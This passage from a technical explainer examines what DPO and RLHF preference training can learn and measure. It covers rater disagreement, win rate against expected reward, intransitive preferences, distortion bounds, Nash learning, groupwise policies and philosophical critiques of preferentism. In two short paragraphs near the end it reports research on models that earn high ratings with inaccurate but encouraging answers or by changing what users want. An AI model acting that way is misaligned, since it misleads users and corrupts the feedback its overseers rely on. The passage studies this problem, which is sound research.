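This limits what DPO can learn, because a preference pair can't show what a rater wanted if neither response provides it. Zhang and colleagues demonstrated this by having GPT-4o judge which of two responses to a PRISM prompt better fitted a chosen value. When the responses came from ordinary sampling, DPO hardly moved the model towards that value, even when 21 different models had written them, and SFT and GRPO did no better.

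They then asked a single model to write four answers reflecting diverse values, and trained on pairs of these answers. The fine-tuned models now beat the original about 70% to 90% of the time. The same judge labelled the pairs and scored the results, so the experiment shows what DPO can learn from such pairs, but not whether people would like the outcome. The researchers used the same method to generate responses for 233,319 human comparisons from 3,603 people, with at least ten people judging the responses to each of 2,582 prompts.

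### Whether averaging solves the problem

Even when raters disagree this much, the average of their judgments can be reliable. If they choose the better model's answer only 58% of the time, 10,000 independent judgments would still estimate the win rate to within 1 point. There is good evidence that averaging helps. Petrova and colleagues found differences between age groups, but still put the probability that their top model, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, was the best at 95.6%. Kirk and colleagues found that larger groups of raters were less likely to pick a model that the wider population disliked. Liu, Liu and Cohan (2024), in *Understanding Reference Policies in Direct Preference Optimization*, cite a correlation of 0.98 between model rankings from length-controlled AlpacaEval 2 and rankings from visitors' votes on the Chatbot Arena website.

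That correlation covers many models of very different ability, so it is little help in comparing two versions of one model that differ by a few points, as is usual when researchers compare DPO with PPO. It also depends on the visitors to one website. In PRISM, OpenAI's GPT models ranked significantly lower than in Chatbot Arena and Zephyr ranked higher, perhaps because PRISM's participants discussed more controversial subjects and fewer programming problems.

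Averaging also keeps any bias that most raters share, and it doesn't protect people whose preferences differ from the majority's. Kirk and colleagues simulated letting 100 Americans choose one model for everyone. All-white groups chose models that suited the American sample better on average than those chosen by representative groups, but suited non-white participants worse.

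## Whether "alignment with human preferences" is a measurable quantity

Researchers who test DPO with people use different measures, such as win rates, shares of acceptable answers and ratings for empathy, and theorists use others. The claim that DPO improves alignment with human preferences could refer to at least six quantities, and a model can improve on one while getting worse on another.

| Quantity | Question it answers | What measuring it requires |
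|---|---|---|
| Prediction of held-out comparisons | How well do the implicit rewards predict labellers' choices on new pairs? | Labelled pairs kept out of training |
| Contextual preference accuracy | How often has training raised the odds of the preferred response over the other? | The same pairs and the reference model |
| Win rate | How often does a judge prefer the model's responses to a baseline's? | Fresh responses and a judge |
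| Expected reward | How high do the model's responses score on average? | A trustworthy reward function |
| Average user utility | How much do users value the responses on average? | A way to compare the strength of different people's preferences |
| Endorsement on reflection | Would people still approve after learning more and thinking it over? | Later feedback, or a prediction of it |

### How the measures come apart

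An overconfident model can predict new labels poorly and still have high contextual preference accuracy. Overfitting can double a model's expected loss on new labels, as in the earlier example with a single label. But if the model still raises the odds of the response that 70% of labellers prefer, its accuracy on the pair is 70%, the highest possible.

Contextual preference accuracy also does not measure how much training has changed the model. If training raises the odds of every preferred response by a tenth of a percent, the model gets the highest possible score, although its text is practically the same as the reference model's.

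Two policies can have the same accuracy by this measure but very different win rates. In the example about boiling eggs, RLHF's best policy and the policy that produces nonsense 90% of the time have the same DPO loss and the same accuracy on the two ordinary answers. If people always prefer an ordinary answer to nonsense, RLHF's policy has a win rate of 55% against the reference model, and the other policy's is 6%.

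Win rate and expected reward can also rank models differently. Suppose model X beats a baseline 60% of the time on every prompt. Model Y beats it 99% of the time on half the prompts and 15% on the rest, or 57% overall, so X has the higher win rate. But under the Bradley-Terry model, a 99% chance of winning means a reward 4.6 points above the baseline's, and a 15% chance means a reward 1.7 points below it. Y's average lead is therefore 1.4 points, compared with 0.4 for X.

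### What a low DPO loss guarantees

Wills and colleagues use standard results about classifiers to show that the DPO loss is a sound proxy for contextual preference accuracy. If a predictor can assign any probability to any pair of responses, its expected loss is lowest when each probability equals the true share of labellers who prefer the first response. That predictor favours the response most labellers prefer in every pair, so it also has the highest possible accuracy.

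Real training stops short of the lowest loss. The calibration inequality limits how much accuracy this can cost:

$$P^* - P(f) \;\le\; \sqrt{2\,\big(\mathcal{L}(f) - \mathcal{L}^*\big)}$$

Here $P(f)$ is the accuracy of a predictor $f$, $\mathcal{L}(f)$ is its expected loss, and the starred quantities are the best any predictor could achieve. If labellers split 70:30 on every pair, $P^*$ is 70%. An excess loss of 0.005 guarantees an accuracy within 10 percentage points of $P^*$.

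The proof starts with a single pair of responses. Let $\eta$ be the true share of people who prefer the first response and $q$ the predicted share. The excess loss on the pair is the KL divergence between $\eta$ and $q$. By Pinsker's inequality, $\eta$ and $q$ differ by at most the square root of half that divergence. A prediction on the wrong side of 50% lowers accuracy by at most twice the difference between $\eta$ and $q$. Together, these two bounds give the inequality for one pair, and averaging over pairs preserves it.

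The bound can be nearly exact. Suppose labellers split 70:30 between two responses and the model gives the majority's choice a probability just under 50%. The excess loss is then 0.082, for which the bound is a shortfall of 41 points. The actual shortfall is 40 points, because the model ranks the minority's choice higher and so agrees with 30% of labellers instead of 70%.

No similar inequality connects this accuracy to the quality of what the model writes. The accuracy is an average over pairs from the dataset's source, and the trained model may produce quite different text. Wills and colleagues also note that likelihood displacement can occur while the accuracy rises.

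### Preferences that no set of scores can fit

The inequality compares DPO with the best predictor of any kind, but DPO can only predict from differences between scores. This restricts which preferences it can represent. For three responses A, B and C with scores $s_A$, $s_B$ and $s_C$, the differences around the triangle always cancel:

$$(s_A - s_B) + (s_B - s_C) + (s_C - s_A) = 0$$

Under the Bradley-Terry model, each difference equals the log-odds that labellers prefer the first response to the second. So anyone who knows the true preferences can add the three log-odds in a triangle and check whether the total is zero. Wills and colleagues prove that if the total is zero for almost every triangle, some set of scores reproduces all the preferences exactly. They call the average squared total the triangle-curl.

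Suppose labellers prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, each 70% of the time. DPO assumes that each response has a score and that the difference between two scores equals the log-odds of preferring one to the other. Those differences must sum to zero around the cycle, but here each log-odds is 0.85 and the total is 2.54, so no scores fit. If labellers compare the three pairs equally often, the best fit gives all three responses the same score and predicts 50% for every pair. DPO then learns nothing from these comparisons, however many there are.

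Majority preferences can form a cycle even when each person's ranking is consistent. If a third of people rank the responses A, B, C, another third B, C, A, and the rest C, A, B, then two thirds prefer A to B, two thirds prefer B to C, and two thirds prefer C to A.

Even preferences with a clear order can fail to fit the Bradley-Terry model. Suppose A beats B, B beats C and A beats C, each 70% of the time. The model multiplies odds along a chain, so A should beat C with odds of 7/3 × 7/3, or 5.4 to 1, which is about 84%. The best fit predicts 64% for each of the first two pairs and 76% for the third. It still gets the order right, so it loses no accuracy, but all three probabilities are wrong.

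Wills and colleagues also show that if the network is flexible enough to represent the best scores, the remaining excess loss is at most the triangle-curl divided by 24. If every true and predicted probability lies between $\delta$ and $1-\delta$, the excess loss is also at least $\delta^2/6$ times the triangle-curl. In their setup, which sometimes draws the same response twice, the cycle has a triangle-curl of 1.44. The bounds are about 0.02 and 0.06, and the actual excess loss is 0.055. A larger network can't reduce this loss because no scores match the cycle, whereas it can reduce the error of a restricted policy.

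Pukdee and colleagues show that when no set of scores fits the preferences, the result depends largely on which pairs people compare most often, as it does with a restricted policy. If labellers in the cycle hardly ever compare A with C, the fitted scores depend almost entirely on the other two pairs. They predict that 84% of people prefer A to C, when in fact 70% prefer C.

A perfect fit, on the other hand, doesn't show that the scores measure anything about people. Pukdee and colleagues prove that Bradley-Terry scores always fit if, for each prompt, one source writes the preferred response and another independently writes the dispreferred one. The score of a response is then

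$$r(x,y) = \log \frac{p_+(y \mid x)}{p_-(y \mid x)}$$

where $p_+$ and $p_-$ are the probabilities that the two sources produce it. The Olmo 3 pairs written by a large and a small model come close to this condition. Their scores measure how much more typical a response is of the large model than of the small one, and this would be true even if people preferred the small model's answers.

### When comparisons favour the less valuable response

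With only two responses, scores can always fit the overall preference, but the response with the higher score may still be worth less to users on average. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, study this problem with a model in which each user has a utility between 0 and 1 for every response. A user picks $y_1$ over $y_2$ with probability

$$\sigma\big(\kappa\,(u(y_1) - u(y_2))\big)$$

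where $\kappa$ is the choice sharpness, which determines how reliably people choose what they value more. (The paper calls it $\beta$, but it has nothing to do with the $\beta$ in DPO.) The table shows a case with a sharpness of 10.

| | Utility of A | Utility of B | Chance of choosing A |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% of users | 0.6 | 0.5 | 73% |
| 30% of users | 0 | 1 | less than 0.01% |
| All users | 0.42 | 0.65 | 51% |

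Most users slightly prefer A, and the minority strongly prefers B. Pooled comparisons favour A by 51% to 49%, although B's average utility is over 50% higher. If the reference model gives each response a 50% probability, DPO with unlimited comparisons and its usual $\beta$ of 0.1 raises A's probability to about 62%, and average utility falls from 0.54 to 0.51. With a much smaller $\beta$, the policy almost always produces A, and average utility falls towards 0.42.

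The comparisons are misleading because a person who cares enormously can still only choose B every time. When people choose less reliably, how often they pick an option depends more on how much they care. At a sharpness of 1, the majority would pick A only 52% of the time and the minority would pick it 27% of the time. B would then win the pooled comparisons by 55% to 45%.

Whether B is better depends on how one compares different people's utilities. If everyone's utilities ran from 0 for their least favourite response to 1 for their favourite, A would average 0.7 and B 0.3. Gölz and colleagues make utilities comparable by assuming that a given difference in utility makes everyone equally likely to choose the response they prefer. One comparison per person can't confirm this assumption, so average utility is harder to measure than a win rate.

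### Distortion and Nash learning

Distortion is the worst-case ratio of the best possible average utility to the average utility a method achieves. In the case above, always choosing A gives a ratio of 0.65/0.42, or about 1.5. Gölz and colleagues look for the worst ratio over all populations, assuming unlimited comparisons and a policy that can represent any distribution. DPO and RLHF are equivalent under these assumptions, so they have the same distortion.

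Nash learning from human feedback, a method from 2023, doesn't score individual responses. It estimates how often people prefer each response to each of the others, then looks for a policy that no other allowed policy beats on average. If people prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, all by the same margin, the solution is to produce each response a third of the time, because any other policy then wins exactly half its comparisons.

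| Method | Distortion with no limit on the policy | Distortion with a KL limit |
|---|---|---|
| Nash learning | about $\kappa/2$ | about $\kappa/2$ |
| DPO and RLHF | at least about $\kappa$, at most of order $\kappa^2$ | can grow exponentially with $\kappa$ |

These approximations hold for large $\kappa$. The exact figure for Nash learning is

$$\frac{\kappa}{2}\cdot\frac{1+e^{-\kappa}}{1-e^{-\kappa}}$$

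The distortion is 1.08 at a sharpness of 1 and 5.0 at a sharpness of 10. Gölz and colleagues suggest that a user might choose the worst possible response over the best one 1% of the time, which implies a sharpness of 4.6 and a distortion of 2.34.

No method can guarantee a better figure from one comparison per user. To prove this, Gölz and colleagues construct a population in which a few people greatly value one response, while everyone else slightly values all the others. The groups are sized so that people split 50:50 on every pair of responses, so the comparisons don't show which response is the valuable one. Nash learning has the best possible guarantee, but it doesn't always find the best response. In the two-response case, it would choose A, as DPO does, because 51% of people prefer A.

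Its advantage over DPO is clearest when the data contain many responses that the model hardly ever writes. Suppose that one user in 5,000 values only B, while all the others value C at 1, A at 0.1 and B at 0. At a sharpness of 10, A beats C in only 2.2 of every 10,000 comparisons, while B beats C in 2.5 because of the rare users who value only B. If nearly all the data consist of comparisons with C, DPO scores B above A, even though almost every user values A more.

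This does no harm if the policy can produce C. But if the reference model almost never writes C, a KL limit can restrict the policy to A and B. RLHF then moves towards B, even though B's average utility is 0.0002 and A's is 0.1. Nash learning instead compares A with B directly, and 73% of people prefer A. If developers choose comparison pairs more unevenly, RLHF's distortion has no upper limit at any given sharpness.

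Oko, Ulichney and colleagues, in *Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited*, show that exponential distortion requires a mismatch between the responses in the preference data and those the reference model generates. They study a version of RLHF that limits the size of rewards. If the two sources match, its distortion is proportional to $\kappa$, which is the best possible up to a constant factor. In a representative case with a mismatch, the distortion is also roughly proportional to $B$, an upper bound on the logarithm of the ratio between the two sources' probabilities for a response. They consider the loss moderate unless the mismatch is extreme.

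The result covers RLHF with limited rewards, but ordinary DPO doesn't limit its implicit rewards. The result still gives developers a reason to collect comparisons of the reference model's responses, as in the 2023 paper's standard procedure, rather than reuse a dataset of other models' responses.

The same mathematics applies to leaderboards such as Chatbot Arena, which fits Bradley-Terry scores to visitors' votes. Gölz and colleagues point out that the top model could be worth less to the average user than a lower-ranked one. This matters because researchers often justify an automatic judge by showing that it agrees with such a leaderboard.

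### Different policies for different groups

All these bounds apply to methods that give everyone the same policy. Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026), in *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, consider a service that has some information about each user, such as their age or settings. In the two-response case, giving A to the majority and B to the minority would produce an average utility of 0.72, which is higher than any single policy can achieve.

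Training a separate policy for each group would work if the groups didn't overlap, but a user may be young, a parent and an expert. Training one for every combination would leave little data for each. GLHF, the method of Brodkey and colleagues, keeps one candidate policy per group and responds to each user with a weighted mixture of the candidates for that user's groups. It uses one comparison per user. With enough data, its distortion in every group, measured against the best single policy for that group, is at most the figure for Nash learning. The number of comparisons it needs grows only logarithmically with the number of groups, but is inversely proportional to the size of the smallest group. If the members of a group share a favourite response that the KL limit allows, the group's distortion approaches 1.

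Brodkey and colleagues tested GLHF on 3,369 people's ratings of four coffees. The learner received only one simulated comparison per person, and the researchers used the ratings to calculate average utility. They defined six overlapping groups, one of which contained everyone. In a second test, a language model played sixteen personas and rated six answers to the question "Why is the sky blue?" The table shows the distortion in whichever group fared worst in each test.

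| Method | Coffee, worst group | Sky answers, worst group |
|---|---|---|
| GLHF with groups | 1.08 | 1.07 |
| GLHF without groups | 1.25 | 1.35 |
| Nash learning | 1.28 | 1.36 |
| Random choice | 1.12 | 1.74 |

For coffee, picking at random served the worst-off group better than learning a single policy for everyone. The learned policies raised average utility by favoring popular options, but this lowered utility for several groups. Picking at random did much worse on the sky answers because two of the six were factually wrong.

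In these tests, the simulated people always chose the option they had rated higher. The worst-case bound is infinite in that case, so typical distortion can be far below it. But both tests involved choosing from a short fixed list, and neither included DPO. They show that knowing a user's groups can help, but not how much it would help a language model that has to write new text.

### Whether preferences are the right target

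Some philosophers and AI researchers object that even a perfect measure of preferences would measure the wrong thing. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, criticise what they call the preferentist approach, which holds that preferences adequately represent what people value, that rational people act to satisfy their preferences, and that an aligned AI system should satisfy them too.

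They argue that people construct preferences from reasons, and that a preference alone doesn't reveal those reasons. Someone may prefer an answer because it is honest or because it is kind. On the next prompt, the more honest answer may not be the kinder one, and the earlier choice doesn't show which the person would endorse.

They also argue that people can't always trade their values against each other, for example when choosing between living in a democracy at serious risk of poverty and living in material security without political freedom. A person may find neither option better without finding them equal. If they were equal, a slightly higher income in one country would make it the better option, but the person may still not prefer it. A single score can only represent one option as better or both as equal, so DPO and RLHF can't represent this third case.

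Preferences also change. One response is to aim for what people would prefer if they were better informed. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues think this helps when people are learning what they want, but not when their values really change or when they have adapted to oppressive conditions. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) adds that preferences exist at several levels, from a momentary wish to a long-term commitment, and that it is unclear which should count. Interaction with an AI system also shapes preferences, so a system that satisfies people by changing what they want can score as well as one that respects what they wanted before.

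*RLHS* (2025) studies a practical form of this problem. When people rate an answer straight away, they have to predict how well it will serve them, and the answer can influence that prediction. An inaccurate but encouraging answer may therefore get a high rating. The paper proposes simulating what happens after the user acts on the answer and collecting feedback only then. In experiments where AI models gave the feedback instead of people, models trained this way served users' underlying interests better than models trained on immediate feedback. A developer could therefore measure immediate approval and approval in hindsight as separate quantities.

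Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose instead aligning an AI system with standards suited to its role, such as those of a good assistant. The people affected by the system would negotiate and agree on these standards. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues accept that learning from preferences can work for narrow tasks, such as planning a trip, where people readily weigh one value against another. *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (2026) also criticises developers for using preferences in place of values, and argues that current methods treat preferences as uniform and unchanging.

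Developers can carry out part of this proposal mainly by changing what they ask labellers. They can ask which answer better meets an agreed standard, then run DPO on the replies. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues note that existing labels are often judgments of this kind already, such as which response follows the instructions better. The volunteers in the 2023 study chose the summary that covered the most important points, which is a fairly clear standard. The objection is much stronger for a general assistant that advises someone for months, because no single question captures what makes an answer good. Changing the question also doesn't settle who should set the standard, or what to do when two parts of it conflict.

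### The case for win rate

Zhang and Ranganath (2025), in *Preference learning made easy*, argue that win rate is the only measure that comparisons can support without further assumptions. They set two requirements for any measure of a model. First, if the model and the baseline each always give one fixed response, the measure must be higher when more people prefer the model's response. Second, it must weight responses by how often the model and the baseline produce them, and prompts by how often they occur in the chosen set.

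"Preference Learning Made Easy: Everything Should Be Understood Through Win Rate" proves that only a form of win rate accounts for both which responses people prefer and how often the model writes them. Accuracy on a dataset's pairs fails the second requirement, because the model may never write those responses.

The proof allows any increasing function to be applied to the preference probabilities before averaging. Averaging the probabilities themselves gives the ordinary win rate, while averaging their log-odds gives expected reward, up to a constant, if the Bradley-Terry model holds. These two measures rank Models X and Y in opposite orders, so researchers have to say which one they mean.

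A win rate also depends on the baseline. In the cycle, a model that always gives response A wins 70% of comparisons against B but only 30% against C. If the Bradley-Terry model holds, the baseline doesn't change which response to each prompt is best, but it still changes the size of a model's lead.

Once researchers fix the population, the prompts, the baseline and the judge, further sampling can confirm or refute a claim such as "DPO raised the win rate from 50% to 58%." Changing any of the four changes the quantity being measured, so the result may not carry over. Alignment with preferences is therefore measurable under fixed conditions, but Zhi-Xuan and colleagues doubt that satisfying preferences is the right goal. The theorem doesn't resolve that doubt because it takes the preferences as given.

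### Which problems RLHF shares

DPO and standard RLHF both fit Bradley-Terry scores, so the triangle test applies equally to both. They also have the same distortion in the analysis by Gölz and colleagues. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues point out that the philosophical objections apply to both as well. Nash learning avoids the triangle problem because it doesn't use scores, but it still treats preferences as the target, and it can't recover how strongly people feel because the comparisons don't contain that information.

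Zhang and Ranganath raise an objection that applies to DPO but not to RLHF. If the reward model is right, the RLHF objective improves only when expected reward rises or the policy moves closer to the reference model. The DPO loss can improve without either change. One reason is that the policy can shift probability to worse responses outside the dataset.

Sampling fresh responses throughout training removes this cause but leaves another, because the loss measures how well the policy predicts people's choices, not how often its own responses win. Suppose people prefer A to B 70% of the time, $\beta$ is 1 and the reference model gives each response 50%. If a policy reduces A's probability from 90% to 70%, its expected DPO loss improves from 0.76 to 0.61, but its win rate against the reference model falls from 58% to 54%. Here the policy at least moves closer to the reference model, but Zhang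 and Ranganath construct examples in which it doesn't. This is another reason to choose among saved versions of a DPO model by win rate, not by loss.

Fine-tuning on preferred responses alone has a more basic limit. Zhang and Ranganath prove that if both responses in each pair come from the starting model, perfect imitation of the preferred ones gives a win rate against that model of

$$0.5 + 2\,\mathbb{E}_x\big[\mathrm{Var}_y(w(x,y))\big]$$

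where $w(x,y)$ is the chance that response $y$ beats a random response from the starting model. In the egg example, this comes to 53%, while always giving the better answer would win 62%. This helps explain why imitating preferred responses achieved so little in the experiments that compared it with DPO.

RLHF's theoretical advantage over DPO does not guarantee better results. Zhang and Ranganath trained 2.8-billion-parameter models on two datasets with four strengths of KL penalty, using one judge model both to label the pairs and to measure win rates. On the Helpful and Harmless data, RLHF's win rate against the starting model ranged from 55% to 70%. When they replaced the learned reward model with the judge's exact preferences, the win rate fell in all eight settings, and in five of them the trained model was worse than the starting model. Across the RLHF variants they tried, the difficulty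 of optimising the objective mattered more than the choice of objective, since the final training loss predicted the win rate better than the strength of the penalty or the accuracy of the preference estimates did.
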